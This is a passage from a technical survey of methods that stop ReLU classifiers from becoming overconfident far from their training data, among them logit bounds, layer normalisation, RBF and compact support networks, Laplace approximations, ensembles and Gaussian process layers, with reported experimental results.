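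A large B also helps with training. Wei and colleagues derive the same formula as a lower bound on the LogitNorm loss, with B = 1/τ. For ten classes and τ = 1, the loss on an example can't fall below 0.80, however well the network classifies it. They warn that such a high bound can make training difficult. Their setting for CIFAR-10 corresponds to B = 25, far above every value in the table.

### Clipped logits and saturating units

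The most direct method is clipping, which replaces any logit above B with B and any logit below −B with −B. Clipping needs only two ReLUs per logit:

ReLU(z + B) − ReLU(z − B) − B

A ReLU network with clipped logits is still a ReLU network. The 2019 theorem doesn't apply to it because logits that have reached a limit have a slope of zero, so their rows in V are identical. The flat tail depends on two slopes cancelling exactly, as in the hat function, but here the designer fixes the weights involved, so training cannot change them. A smooth alternative, B·tanh(z/B), approaches the same limits.

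Far along a ray, every logit that was rising ends at B and every logit that was falling ends at −B. If m of the K logits rise (and the rest fall), the confidence settles at

1 / (m + (K − m)e^(−2B))

With ten classes and B = 3.4, the confidence is 0.99 if one logit rises, 0.50 if two do and 0.20 if five do. If all ten rise or all ten fall, it is 0.1, as aim (b) requires.

The ordinary training loss doesn't determine which of these cases occurs. In the earlier two-class example, the logits are 0.3x + 1 and 0.1x + 2. Both rise with x, so when they are clipped at B = 3.4, both are at the limit from x = 14 onwards and the confidence is 0.5. Subtracting 0.2x from both logits leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but one logit now rises and the other falls, so the confidence after clipping settles at 0.999. A developer who clips a trained network could get either result, because the two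 unclipped networks have the same loss on any training data.

Bounded hidden units have a similar effect. A sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the weighted sum of its inputs, so its output lies between 0 and 1. Far along a ray, each sigmoid unit in the first layer approaches a constant, usually 0 or 1. The input to the later layers therefore approaches a constant, and so do the logits. A single layer of such units anywhere in the network bounds the logits, as long as no skip connection bypasses it.

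The values at which the outputs level off are largely accidental. They depend on which units remain on and on those units' output weights. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the curve reaches 9 at both ends. Outside that range, the network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

The bound from such a layer is also loose. With 512 sigmoid units and output weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the logit of one class can exceed another's by 102, even without bias terms.

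Rocha and colleagues consider a network whose output levels off at a plausible value more dangerous in one respect than one whose output grows without bound, because people are less likely to suspect it. Classifiers have the same problem if their logits level off with a lead of ordinary size, because the earlier rule of rejecting any lead above the familiar range then fails to reject the input.

### Comparing directions instead of lengths

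A cosine classifier bounds the logits by discarding the length of the feature vector, which is the output of the last hidden layer. Each class has a weight vector, and the class's logit is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the feature vector, divided by a constant τ. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the bound B is 1/τ.

If an image's features are exactly 1,000 times those of a training example, the classifier gives both the same confidence. In a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying an input by 1,000 also multiplies its features by 1,000, so the confidence doesn't change. With offsets, if the features keep growing as the input moves outward along a ray, their direction approaches a limit, and so does the confidence. The limiting confidence is high if that direction is close to one class's weight vector and far from the others.

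Some methods use cosines without keeping their bound. *The Compact Support Neural Network* (Barbu and Mou, 2021) describes Generalized ODIN as a competing detection method. Generalized ODIN divides a class-specific score, such as a cosine, by a second function of the input, so the ratio stays bounded only if that function stays away from zero.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation is much more common than any of these methods. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the standard formula. For a layer with d activations x₁, …, x_d, let μ be their mean and σ² their variance. Each activation becomes

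γ_i (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β_i

where γ_i and β_i are learned constants and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Before the scaling by γ_i, the squares of the normalised activations add up to less than d, however large the input is. If the output layer comes next, the sizes of its weights and of γ and β therefore set a limit on every logit.

Rashid and colleagues conclude that networks with layer normalisation don't become arbitrarily confident far from their training data, whereas networks with only batch normalisation still can. But their test rules out only confidence that converges to 1, so a layer-normalised network whose confidence settles at 0.9999 passes.

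Along a path x + λv, the output approaches a constant that depends on the direction v but not on the starting point x. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) derive this limit for a network with one hidden layer in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*. If we ignore ε, doubling all the activations doubles both their distance from the mean and their spread, so the normalised values don't change. The first layer's sums are W(x + λv) + b. As λ grows, λWv dominates, and the normalised values approach those of Wv alone.

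The toy network from the first section shows how high that constant can be. For positive x its logits are 2x, −x and 1, and its training examples lie between −1 and 1. Layer normalisation usually acts on hidden activations, but applying it to the three logits, with the same γ for each and β = 0, gives these confidences:

| x | Without normalisation | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
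| 3 | 0.993 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

With γ = 1, the limit is a moderate 0.77, but the network's confidence at the edge of its data is only 0.65. Raising γ to 3 increases these to 0.99 and 0.92. Since γ is learned, ordinary training can raise it to make the network more confident on the training examples.

### What one normalisation layer proves

Yue and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Their networks estimate an action's future reward, and these estimates can grow without limit when the program learns only from stored data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) uses layer normalisation to address the same problem, because the size of the output weights then bounds the estimates, even for actions outside the data.

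Yue and colleagues also examined how much changing the prediction at one point affects the prediction at another. In an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, adjusting the output at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. With layer normalisation, the influence was greatest at the adjusted point and declined with distance. They describe their mathematical account of this effect as an intuition, not a rigorous proof.

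Ziomek and colleagues proved a more general result for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with a squared loss. If the network contains at least one layer normalisation, its output, averaged over random initial weights, stays within a fixed bound for every input. The bound is

N √(C · y_max / λ_min)

where N is the number of training examples, C is a constant of the architecture and y_max is the largest target in absolute value. λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how similar the training examples are to one another under the network's kernel. With 50,000 examples and all the other quantities equal to 1, the bound is 50,000. Ziomek and colleagues point out that it covers the worst case and may be far from tight.

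The normalisation formula already bounds the output of a single network with fixed weights, so we don't need this theorem for that case. But the formula's bound depends on the final weights, which could be enormous. Ziomek and colleagues show that some normalised networks can fit their training data perfectly with weights that make the output at a given distant point arbitrarily large. Their theorem rules this out on average for very wide networks trained by gradient descent.

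In the experiments, finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 units behaved as the theory predicts. Without layer normalisation, the outputs continued in a straight line beyond the data. Adding one normalisation layer in any position made them level off quickly.

The bound sometimes improved accuracy too. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins, using only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On larger proteins, the networks with layer normalisation had an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary network. Within the training range, all the networks scored about the same. Ziomek and colleagues do not claim to have solved extrapolation, and they note that continuing a linear trend is sometimes the right prediction. These tests also involved predicting numbers, so they provide no evidence about a classifier's confidence.

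### Where transformers stand

Skip connections can carry a growing signal past a normalisation layer, so where a transformer normalises matters. The original 2017 design normalises the sum after each skip connection is added, which puts the last normalisation directly before the output layer. Most later transformers instead normalise the input to each attention or feed-forward block. This leaves the sum carried by the skip connections unbounded, but a final normalisation before the output layer removes the growth, so the logits are bounded in both designs.

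Transformers of these kinds therefore can't become certain in the limit, although the GELU units inside them can grow without bound. The same argument covers the simpler normalisation used in many recent models, which doesn't subtract the mean. Ziomek and colleagues also mention large transformers that work well with a scaled tanh in place of layer normalisation, and suspect that the tanh works because it levels off in a similar way.

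The limit hardly matters for text, because a language model receives words as vectors from a fixed list, and a user can't multiply those vectors by 1,000. It is more relevant to transformers that read images or sensor values.

In an image transformer that normalises only the input to each block and classifies from an average over image patches, each block adds a bounded amount to the main path. If we scale up the image far enough, the patches outweigh everything the blocks add. The final layer then classifies the image almost entirely by the direction of its raw patch vectors, which it was not trained to do.

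The constant at which a bounded network settles may still be harmless. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports the drift towards an even split, described earlier, in both convolutional networks and transformers. The test data included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. But results on such pictures do not determine the limit along a ray, and the paper's mathematical explanation covers only a simplified class of ReLU networks.

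### Features that fade with distance

A radial basis function (RBF) network achieves what a bound on the logits alone cannot. It stores a set of centres, and each of its units responds strongly near its own centre and hardly at all elsewhere. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyse, the N training examples x₁, …, x_N are the centres, and the logit of class k is

f_k(x) = Σ_l a_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

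where the sum runs over the examples, a_kl is a learned coefficient and γ controls how quickly the response fades.

Theorem 3.2 in their paper specifies how far away is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their coefficients over all the examples, and let D be the largest of these totals. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(D / ln(1 + Kε))

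then every class probability is within ε of 1/K.

Each exponential is at most exp(−γr²), so any two logits differ by at most D·exp(−γr²). Under the condition on r, this difference is at most ln(1 + Kε). By the softmax formula, every probability then lies between 1/(K(1 + Kε)) and (1 + Kε)/K. The upper limit equals 1/K + ε and the lower limit is at least 1/K − ε, so every probability is within ε of 1/K.

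If γ = 1, D = 20, K = 10 and ε = 0.01, then D / ln(1 + Kε) = 20 / ln 1.1 ≈ 210. The square root of ln 210 is about 2.3, so the confidence is at most 0.11 at any point at least 2.3 units from every training example. Making D a hundred times larger increases this distance only to 3.2. Near the examples, the logits can be as large as the coefficients allow, so the network can still be confident there.

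RBF networks therefore meet aim (b) in every direction, and the guarantee holds at every point beyond an explicit distance. This makes it stronger than a limit along almost every ray. The logits need no further constraint because they shrink as the features shrink.

Whether the guarantee is useful depends on γ and on what distance means for the data. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.042 in each of its 3,072 values moves it 2.3 units. With γ = 1, that is far enough for the guarantee to apply, so a slightly brighter copy of a training image would get almost uniform confidence unless it was close to another training example. With γ = 0.0001, the required distance is 231 units. No two valid images are more than about 55 units apart, so the theorem wouldn't apply to any of them.

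For images, researchers usually put the RBF units on top of a network that turns the pixels into more meaningful features. The combined network is hard to train. Barbu and Mou put an RBF layer on an 18-layer residual network and got a CIFAR-10 test error of 18.4%, compared with 6.0% for an ordinary network, most likely, they think, because training got stuck in a poor local optimum.

Barbu and Mou also tested DUQ, an RBF classifier with a better training method that uses a special procedure to update the centres and a penalty on the gradient. Its test error was 6.7%. But its average AUROC on three sets of ordinary OOD images was 85.9%, slightly below the ordinary network's 86.5%, so fading features didn't help with aim (c) in this case.

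### The compact support neuron

Hein and colleagues called it a "very important open problem" to prove a similar result for a class of neural networks. The hand-built ReLU functions of an earlier section vanish far away, but ordinary training doesn't preserve them. Barbu and Mou build the same property into the neuron itself. Leaving out an offset that they usually set to zero, its output is

ReLU(s(R − ‖x‖² − ‖w‖²) + 2w·x)

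where w is the neuron's weight vector, R sets its reach and s is a shape parameter between 0 and 1.

At s = 0, this is an ordinary ReLU neuron with doubled weights. At s = 1, it becomes ReLU(R − ‖x − w‖²), which is zero for every input at a distance of √R or more from w. For any s above zero, the term −s‖x‖² outweighs 2w·x far enough from the origin, because a square grows faster than a linear term. The neuron is therefore nonzero only inside a ball with centre w/s and squared radius R + ‖w‖²(1/s² − 1). This property of being zero outside a bounded region is called "compact support".

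With a single input, w = 2 and R = 1, the neuron is on in these ranges:

| s | On for x between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and infinity |
| 0.1 | 0.08 and 39.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 and 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 and 4.3 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 |

In a compact support neural network, a layer of these neurons comes directly before the output layer. If an input lies outside all their balls, every neuron in that layer outputs zero. The output layer has no offsets, so the logits are also all zero and the confidence is exactly 1/K. Unequal offsets could bring back high confidence on every distant input, as in the hand-built networks.

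Barbu and Mou prove that such networks can still approximate any function in a broad class (the functions whose p-th power has a finite integral) as closely as desired. Because ‖x‖² is quadratic, the network is no longer piecewise linear in the inputs to this layer, so the 2019 theorem doesn't apply.

### Training it and testing it

Training these neurons from scratch at s = 1 is difficult. As in an RBF network, the loss has many local optima. It also has flat stretches between them, because an example outside every ball produces no gradient and so can't pull a neuron towards itself. Barbu and Mou avoid this by starting with an ordinary network and gradually bending its neurons:

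1. Train an ordinary ReLU network and freeze all but its last two layers.
2. Rescale the frozen part's output features so that their squared lengths are close to 1 on the training examples.
3. Raise s in small steps from 0 towards 1 while continuing to train the last two layers.
4. Keep a value of s at which the error is still acceptable, then train the whole network for a few more rounds.

Barbu and Mou could raise s to 1 on a two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking half-moons. The training and test errors were close to zero, and the confidence was 0.5 almost everywhere except near the examples. On real image features, with hundreds of dimensions, the test error eventually increased as s approached 1. They attribute this to the large distances between examples in high dimensions. The centres are far from the examples, so each neuron needs a wide radius to reach any of them.

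The next table compares the final networks' test errors and AUROCs, both in percent. Each AUROC is an average over three sets of OOD images.

| Trained on | Measure | Ordinary | RBF layer | Compact support | Five ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Test error | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MNIST | AUROC | 98.9 | 96.1 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test error | 6.0 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
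| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 86.5 | 77.7 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Test error | 26.2 | 50.2 | 24.5 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 76.6 | 67.1 | 80.5 | 80.4 |

The compact support network was about as accurate as the ordinary one and somewhat better at detecting unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10 the gain was small, and combining five ordinary networks gave better results on both measures. ACET, which has no guarantee, reached 89.7% on the same three sets, though with a test error of 8.4%. Barbu and Mou also used test errors to choose s, which may make their results look slightly better than they would on fresh data.

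None of these test images was far away in the theorem's sense. For inputs that are, the confidence depends on how the features behave, because the balls surround feature vectors, not images, and an ordinary ReLU network computes those features. If at least one feature keeps growing along a ray, the feature vector eventually leaves every ball, the compact support neurons turn off, and the confidence falls to exactly 1/K. The same growth makes an ordinary ReLU network certain. If all the features stop changing along the ray, they could stop inside a ball, and the confidence may then stay above 1/K.

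At ordinary distances the guarantee is weaker, because two very different images can have nearly the same features. If a photograph of an unknown animal has features close to those of a cat, it falls inside the balls for the cat class, and the network can be as confident as it is about a real cat. Barbu and Mou acknowledge that confident mistakes on images therefore remain possible. They suggest using several compact support layers to shrink the set of images that can activate the neurons, but did not test this.

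## Does averaging over uncertain weights remove it?

All the methods so far use one fixed set of trained weights. Many other sets would fit the training data almost as well, and their predictions can disagree far from that data. A Bayesian network averages the predictions from all these sets, counting the more plausible ones more heavily. Far from the data, the averaged confidence stays below certainty, as aim (a) requires, but it can still settle at 0.99 or higher. A ReLU network of finite size generally has too little uncertainty to bring the average to an even split.

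### A distribution over weights

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights before any data are seen. This is usually a Gaussian centred on zero with variance σ₀². The training data make weights that fit them more probable and other weights less probable. The resulting distribution is the posterior, and the network's prediction is its softmax output averaged over the posterior.

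Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network with millions of weights. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian, in three steps:

1. Train the network as usual and put the centre of the Gaussian at the trained weights.
2. Measure how sharply the training loss, summed over the examples, curves around that point. The matrix H records this curvature.
3. Set the covariance matrix of the weights to Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

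The variance is small where the loss rises steeply, because the data determine the weights closely there, and it stays at σ₀² where the loss is flat. A developer can add the method to a finished network without retraining. The version that takes the least compute, last-layer Laplace, gives only the output layer a distribution and leaves all earlier weights fixed.

With two classes, the prediction depends only on the lead of one class over the other. If the weights of the last layer are Gaussian, the lead is Gaussian too, with some mean m and variance v. The average probability then has no exact formula, but a good approximation, known as the probit approximation, is

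confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)), where z = m / √(1 + (π/8)v)

A lead of exactly 4 gives a confidence of 0.98. If the lead has a mean of 4 and a variance of 10, z is 1.8 and the confidence is 0.86. z always has the same sign as m, so the predicted class never changes. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the method therefore does not reduce accuracy.

The formula amounts to a temperature of √(1 + (π/8)v), which varies with the input. As with the other input-dependent temperatures, confidence far from the training data depends on how fast the temperature grows.

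### Why the confidence stops short of certainty

Beyond the last bend on a ray, the features are an affine function of the distance. The mean lead is the sum of the features weighted by the trained weights, so it grows in proportion to the distance. The variance of the lead grows with the square of the distance, so the square root in the denominator of z also grows in proportion to the distance. Because the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, z approaches a constant.

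Kristiadi and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let μ be the vector of trained last-layer weights and λ_min the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance in the best-determined direction. If the features have length r, the mean lead is at most ‖μ‖r and its variance is at least λ_min r². In the limit, then,

|z| ≤ ‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ_min)

A similar bound holds for a Gaussian over all the layers if we treat the network's output as linear in small changes to the weights. Both proofs work for any Gaussian with positive variance in every direction, whether or not it comes from Bayesian inference.

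Suppose the network has a single feature equal to the distance s, and its output weight has mean 2 and variance 0.5. The lead then has mean 2s and variance 0.5s². For comparison, the last column of the table uses a variance that grows with s³.

| s | Fixed weight | Variance 0.5s² | Variance 0.5s³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.988 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.61 |
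| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.51 |

With quadratic variance the confidence levels off at 0.989. This meets aim (a) but is still above the hospital's threshold of 0.9.

The probit formula is only an approximation, and the true average is even higher. Far from the data, each value of the weight gives a nearly certain prediction, and the weight's sign determines the predicted class. The exact average therefore tends to the probability that the weight is positive, which is 0.998 for a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 0.5.

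The voting argument also applies to more than two classes, a case the theorems of Kristiadi and colleagues don't cover. If the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution with positive variance in every direction, every class wins in a nonzero fraction of the draws. No class can then have a limiting share of exactly 1, though the argument doesn't rule out a share of 0.9999.

### What the prior variance can change

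A larger prior variance σ₀² makes the weights more uncertain. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that increasing σ₀² never raises the confidence, and that the confidence approaches that of the ordinary network as σ₀² shrinks to zero.

But the data limit how much a larger σ₀² can lower the confidence. In the example, the weight's variance of 0.5 could come from a curvature of 1.9 and a prior variance of 10, since 1/(1.9 + 1/10) = 0.5. If the trained weight stays at 2, an infinite prior variance raises the weight's variance only to 0.53, and the confidence far from the data falls from 0.989 to 0.988.

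More data of the same kind make the problem worse. A hundred times as many examples would raise the curvature to 190, and the limit would then differ from 1 by less than one part in a billion billion. The new examples would be no closer to the distant input, but they would reduce the uncertainty about a weight that the network also uses there.

If no training example activates a feature, the curvature in the direction of its weight is zero, so the weight keeps its full prior variance however many examples there are. Last-layer Laplace should therefore work best when a distant input activates features that the training examples did not, and worst when it activates the same features more strongly.

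A very large prior variance also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues choose σ₀² after training, balancing high probabilities for the true labels of held-out images against high entropy on images of uniform noise. Their far-away test images are also uniform noise, multiplied by 100 or 2,000. The tuning thus favours the directions they test, and their results are weaker evidence about other directions.

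### What the 2020 experiments found

For the four two-class networks described earlier, temperature scaling left the MMC above 95% on noise multiplied by 100, where the ideal is 50%. Last-layer Laplace reduced it to 67.5% for MNIST, 53.5% for CIFAR-100, 51.2% for SVHN and 50.6% for CIFAR-10. The AUROC was at least 93.6% in every case.

Confidence on familiar images also fell, from 99.9% to 79.4% for the digits and from 96.3% to 76.4% for CIFAR-10. The predicted classes stayed the same, but with confidences this low, a system with a threshold of 0.9 would send a large share of its ordinary cases to the doctor.

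Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with all the classes, on noise multiplied by 2,000. They compared last-layer Laplace with two versions that cover every layer. The diagonal version ignores correlations between weights, and the Kronecker-factored version keeps those within each layer in compressed form. The table shows the MMC on the noise, in percent. The ideal is 1% for CIFAR-100 and 10% for the others.

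| Trained on | Ordinary | Last-layer | Diagonal | Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| SVHN | 98.7 | 27.5 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

The last-layer result for CIFAR-10 is about as good as the procedure allows. Kristiadi and colleagues averaged over 100 random draws of the weights. If each of the 100 resulting networks were certain of its answer, and the answers were spread at random over ten classes, the most common class would typically get about 15 of them by chance, giving an averaged confidence of about 15%.

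On MNIST the same method failed almost completely. The network's confidence on the noise was 99.9%, and the AUROC was 9.6%, so the noise usually received higher confidence than real digits. The Kronecker-factored version reached an AUROC of 97.3%, so the uncertainty needed to detect the noise lay in this network's earlier layers. The last-layer version barely changed the confidence on real digits (98.4% instead of 99.2%), which suggests that it gave the output weights very little variance.

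The paper's title says that being Bayesian, "even just a bit", fixes overconfidence. For two classes this is correct in the sense of aim (a), because the limit of the confidence is below 1. But a confidence of 99.9% on noise also satisfies aim (a), and no threshold that anyone would set in practice would reject that input. Much of the paper's text uses the more accurate word "mitigate".

Last-layer Laplace had a modest effect on ordinary OOD images. For the CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the MMC on house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4% because the method mostly lowered all the confidences together.

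It takes little computing time, though. Fitting it to the CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds, and classifying the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The Kronecker-factored version took 151 seconds to classify the same test set.

### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network, runs each input through it many times with a different random selection of units switched off, and averages the results. The network used in each run is still a ReLU network.

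Each member therefore becomes certain along almost every ray, and the average probability of each class tends to the fraction of members that predict it. If four of five networks predict the same class, the confidence tends to 0.8. If all five agree, it tends to 1, and the ensemble fails even aim (a). Five members also can't produce an even split over ten classes, because they can predict at most five different classes, so the lowest possible limit for the confidence is 0.2.

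Ulmer and Cinà prove a general version for a single growing feature, provided every member meets their condition on V. They show that four measures of uncertainty converge to fixed values: confidence, entropy, the variance of the members' probabilities, and mutual information. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, so it measures only how much the members disagree.

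Those values need not be low. When every member is certain, the mutual information equals the entropy of the vote, which is zero if the vote is unanimous and 0.50 if it is four to one (with natural logarithms). The value therefore depends on how much the members disagree, and nothing in ordinary training makes them disagree far from the data. In plots by Ulmer and Cinà for a toy dataset of two half-moons, dropout and a standard ensemble both had large open areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less pronounced for an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ.

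In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested several such methods on data with two inputs and two classes. Most of the training points lay within 30 units of the origin, and the most distant test points were 700 to 1,000 units away. At those distances, the ensembles and dropout gave probabilities close to 1 with almost no disagreement. In a search over network sizes and training settings, the only networks that gave less extreme predictions also did badly on data similar to the training data. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a bounded activation, sometimes helped, but not consistently.

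Certainty far from the data could be correct in this experiment, because the rule that generated the data spreads one class more widely than the other, so a very distant point almost certainly belongs to the wider class. But the networks had no examples there to support that conclusion. When Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, which makes 0.5 the right probability everywhere, the predictions of the ensembles and dropout far from the data varied greatly with the direction and the training settings.

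Ensembles have a mixed record on ordinary OOD images. Barbu and Mou found that five networks detected them somewhat better than one. In a comparison described below, an ensemble did better than a single network on two image collections and worse on the other two. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) reports a more basic objection to dropout, that the spread of its predictions may reflect the randomness of the outcomes instead of uncertainty about the model.

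### Would the exact posterior do better?

The Laplace approximation describes a single peak of the posterior, around one trained network. Ensembles sample several peaks, but with only a few networks. Either method could miss much disagreement between networks in the exact posterior.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, found evidence of this in small ReLU networks that predict a number. They limited the first layer to 200,000 randomly drawn settings so they could calculate the average over the last layer's weights exactly. In some cases with ten inputs, up to 98% of the settings contributed noticeably to the prediction. The distribution of predictions often had several peaks, so an approximation built around one of them would understate the uncertainty. In a second experiment, which used settings chosen to fit the data especially well,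 the uncertainty did not shrink as the network and the training set grew in proportion to each other.

These experiments used test inputs from the training distribution, so the results do not directly apply to distant inputs. Far from the data, averaging over the exact posterior would probably give less confident predictions than the Laplace approximation does. But it would still average ReLU networks that are each fully confident, and the result would be evenly split between classes only if the data happened to favour no class in that direction.

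The overconfidence then comes partly from the choice of model. A Bayesian who considers only ReLU networks with finitely many units has assumed that the function eventually stops bending. If the data determine the slope of the last linear piece, being confident when extrapolating along it is consistent with that assumption. Grefsrud and colleagues similarly suggest that extreme probabilities far from the data may be inherent to using ReLU networks, much as a linear regression is uninformative when extended too far. A model that assumes the function keeps bending outside the data would behave differently.

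### Adding infinitely many units

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) acknowledge that Bayesian ReLU networks can still be overconfident far from the data. They attribute this to the variance growing only quadratically. Their remedy adds infinitely many ReLU units, so that new bends keep occurring however far an input is from the data.

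With a single input x, a unit that bends at c outputs x − c once x has passed c. If its output weight is random with mean zero, it adds nothing to the mean prediction, and its contribution to the variance is proportional to (x − c)². With finitely many units, the total variance is quadratic beyond the last bend. If the bends instead lie along the whole line from zero to infinity, x keeps passing new ones. As the units become denser and their individual weights smaller, the sum becomes an integral:

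σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

The constant σ² sets the scale. A mirrored set of units covers negative x, and with several inputs the method averages the result over them. The variance grows from 0.0003σ² at x = 0.1 to about 333,000σ² at x = 100.

The ReLU-GP residual method doesn't need to store the infinite set of units, because their sum is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and the formula above gives its variance at any point. The method adds random noise of this variance to each logit of an existing Bayesian network, independently for each class.

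The mean lead still grows in proportion to the distance, but its standard deviation now grows as the distance to the power 1.5, so z shrinks like one over the square root of the distance. In the last column of the table above, which shows this case, the confidence rises to a peak of 0.92 near s = 2, then falls to 0.61 at s = 100 and 0.51 at s = 10,000. Theorem 4 of the paper proves that for any number of classes K and any input except the origin, the probability of every class tends to 1/K as the input is scaled up. This achieves aim (b), and unlike the 2019 theorem, the result has no exceptional rays.

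The analysis rests on three assumptions:

- The training data lie close to the origin, after shifting and rescaling if necessary, so that the added variance hardly affects them.
- The network's output is linear in small changes to its weights.
- A multi-class version of the probit formula replaces the exact average.

The limit itself does not seem to depend on the last two. For any draw of the weights, the logits of a ReLU network grow at most in proportion to the distance. The added noise grows faster and has the same distribution for every class, so far enough out it alone determines which class has the largest logit, and each class is equally likely to have it. With a finite number of draws, the measured confidence would stay somewhat above 1/K, for the same reason as before.

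To test the theorem, Kristiadi and colleagues scaled up real test images from the four collections. With last-layer Laplace alone, confidence did not fall to 1/K, an even split among the K classes, on any of them, and MNIST was again the worst case. With the added noise, confidence fell to 1/K at a fairly small scale factor and stayed almost unchanged on the original images.

Ordinary OOD images are too close to the origin for this noise to affect them much. The full method therefore applies the same construction to the outputs of the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the familiar ones. The next table shows the average FPR95, in percent, over five sets of these ordinary images.

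| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplace with ReLU-GP residual | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The improvement on MNIST is large, but on CIFAR-100 the rate is still 63%, and guaranteeing a confidence of exactly 1/K at infinity makes little difference there.

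These figures come from a version whose noise levels the team tuned partly on artificial noise images. Tuning on familiar images alone gave an FPR95 of 29.6% on CIFAR-10, about the same as plain Laplace. Adding the noise images slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. Replacing the noise images with photographs improved detection but worsened calibration further. A single scale for each layer can't produce high variance on unfamiliar images and low variance on familiar ones close to them.

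The method requires no retraining. At prediction time it adds one extra pass through the network, one variance calculation per layer and, for each draw, one random number per class. This is little computation compared with the repeated passes that a Bayesian network often needs.

The added variance depends only on the input's position and the chosen scale, so the data never change it. As with the temperature T₀(1 + s(x)²) built from a switch function, a designer decides in advance that uncertainty should grow with distance, and how fast. In the Bayesian version, the designer justifies that decision as a belief that the true function may keep bending.

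### Gaussian process output layers

Another kind of Gaussian process can replace the output layer. With a radial basis function kernel, the function's values at two points are related only if the points are close together. Far from every training example, the data therefore don't constrain the function. Its mean returns to zero and its variance to the prior value, so the prediction is an even split between the classes. In the experiment by Grefsrud and colleagues, a Gaussian process classifier gave about 0.5 on the distant points, regardless of the number of training examples.

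Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give a reason to want an even split. If the true label probabilities outside the familiar region could be anything, and a classifier should do as well as possible in the worst case, then under common scoring rules its unique best prediction there is 1/K for each of the K classes. They add that the worst case can be too pessimistic. For an unfamiliar pickup truck, for example, leaning towards "truck" is sensible.

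Gaussian processes work poorly on raw pixels, so deep kernel learning places one on top of a neural network's features and trains both together. When Kristiadi and colleagues tested it on noise multiplied by 2,000, its MMC was 58.6% for MNIST and 56.5% for CIFAR-10, far above 10%. The noise was still easy to separate from familiar images, with AUROCs of 99.7% and 98.5%. Results on ordinary images varied. The CIFAR-100 version had an AUROC of only 63.1% on house numbers, compared with 78.8% for the ordinary network.

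One weakness is that the process measures distances between features, and an unfamiliar image can have almost the same features as a familiar one, as with compact support neurons. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this "feature collapse" and constrains the network so that distances between features are neither much smaller nor much larger than distances between inputs.

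SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) combines the two ideas. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced it, and Liu and colleagues developed it further. SNGP modifies a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input. It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process and uses spectral normalisation to limit how much each correction can change when its input changes. On the half-moons, either modification alone left areas of high confidence away from the data, and using both removed them.

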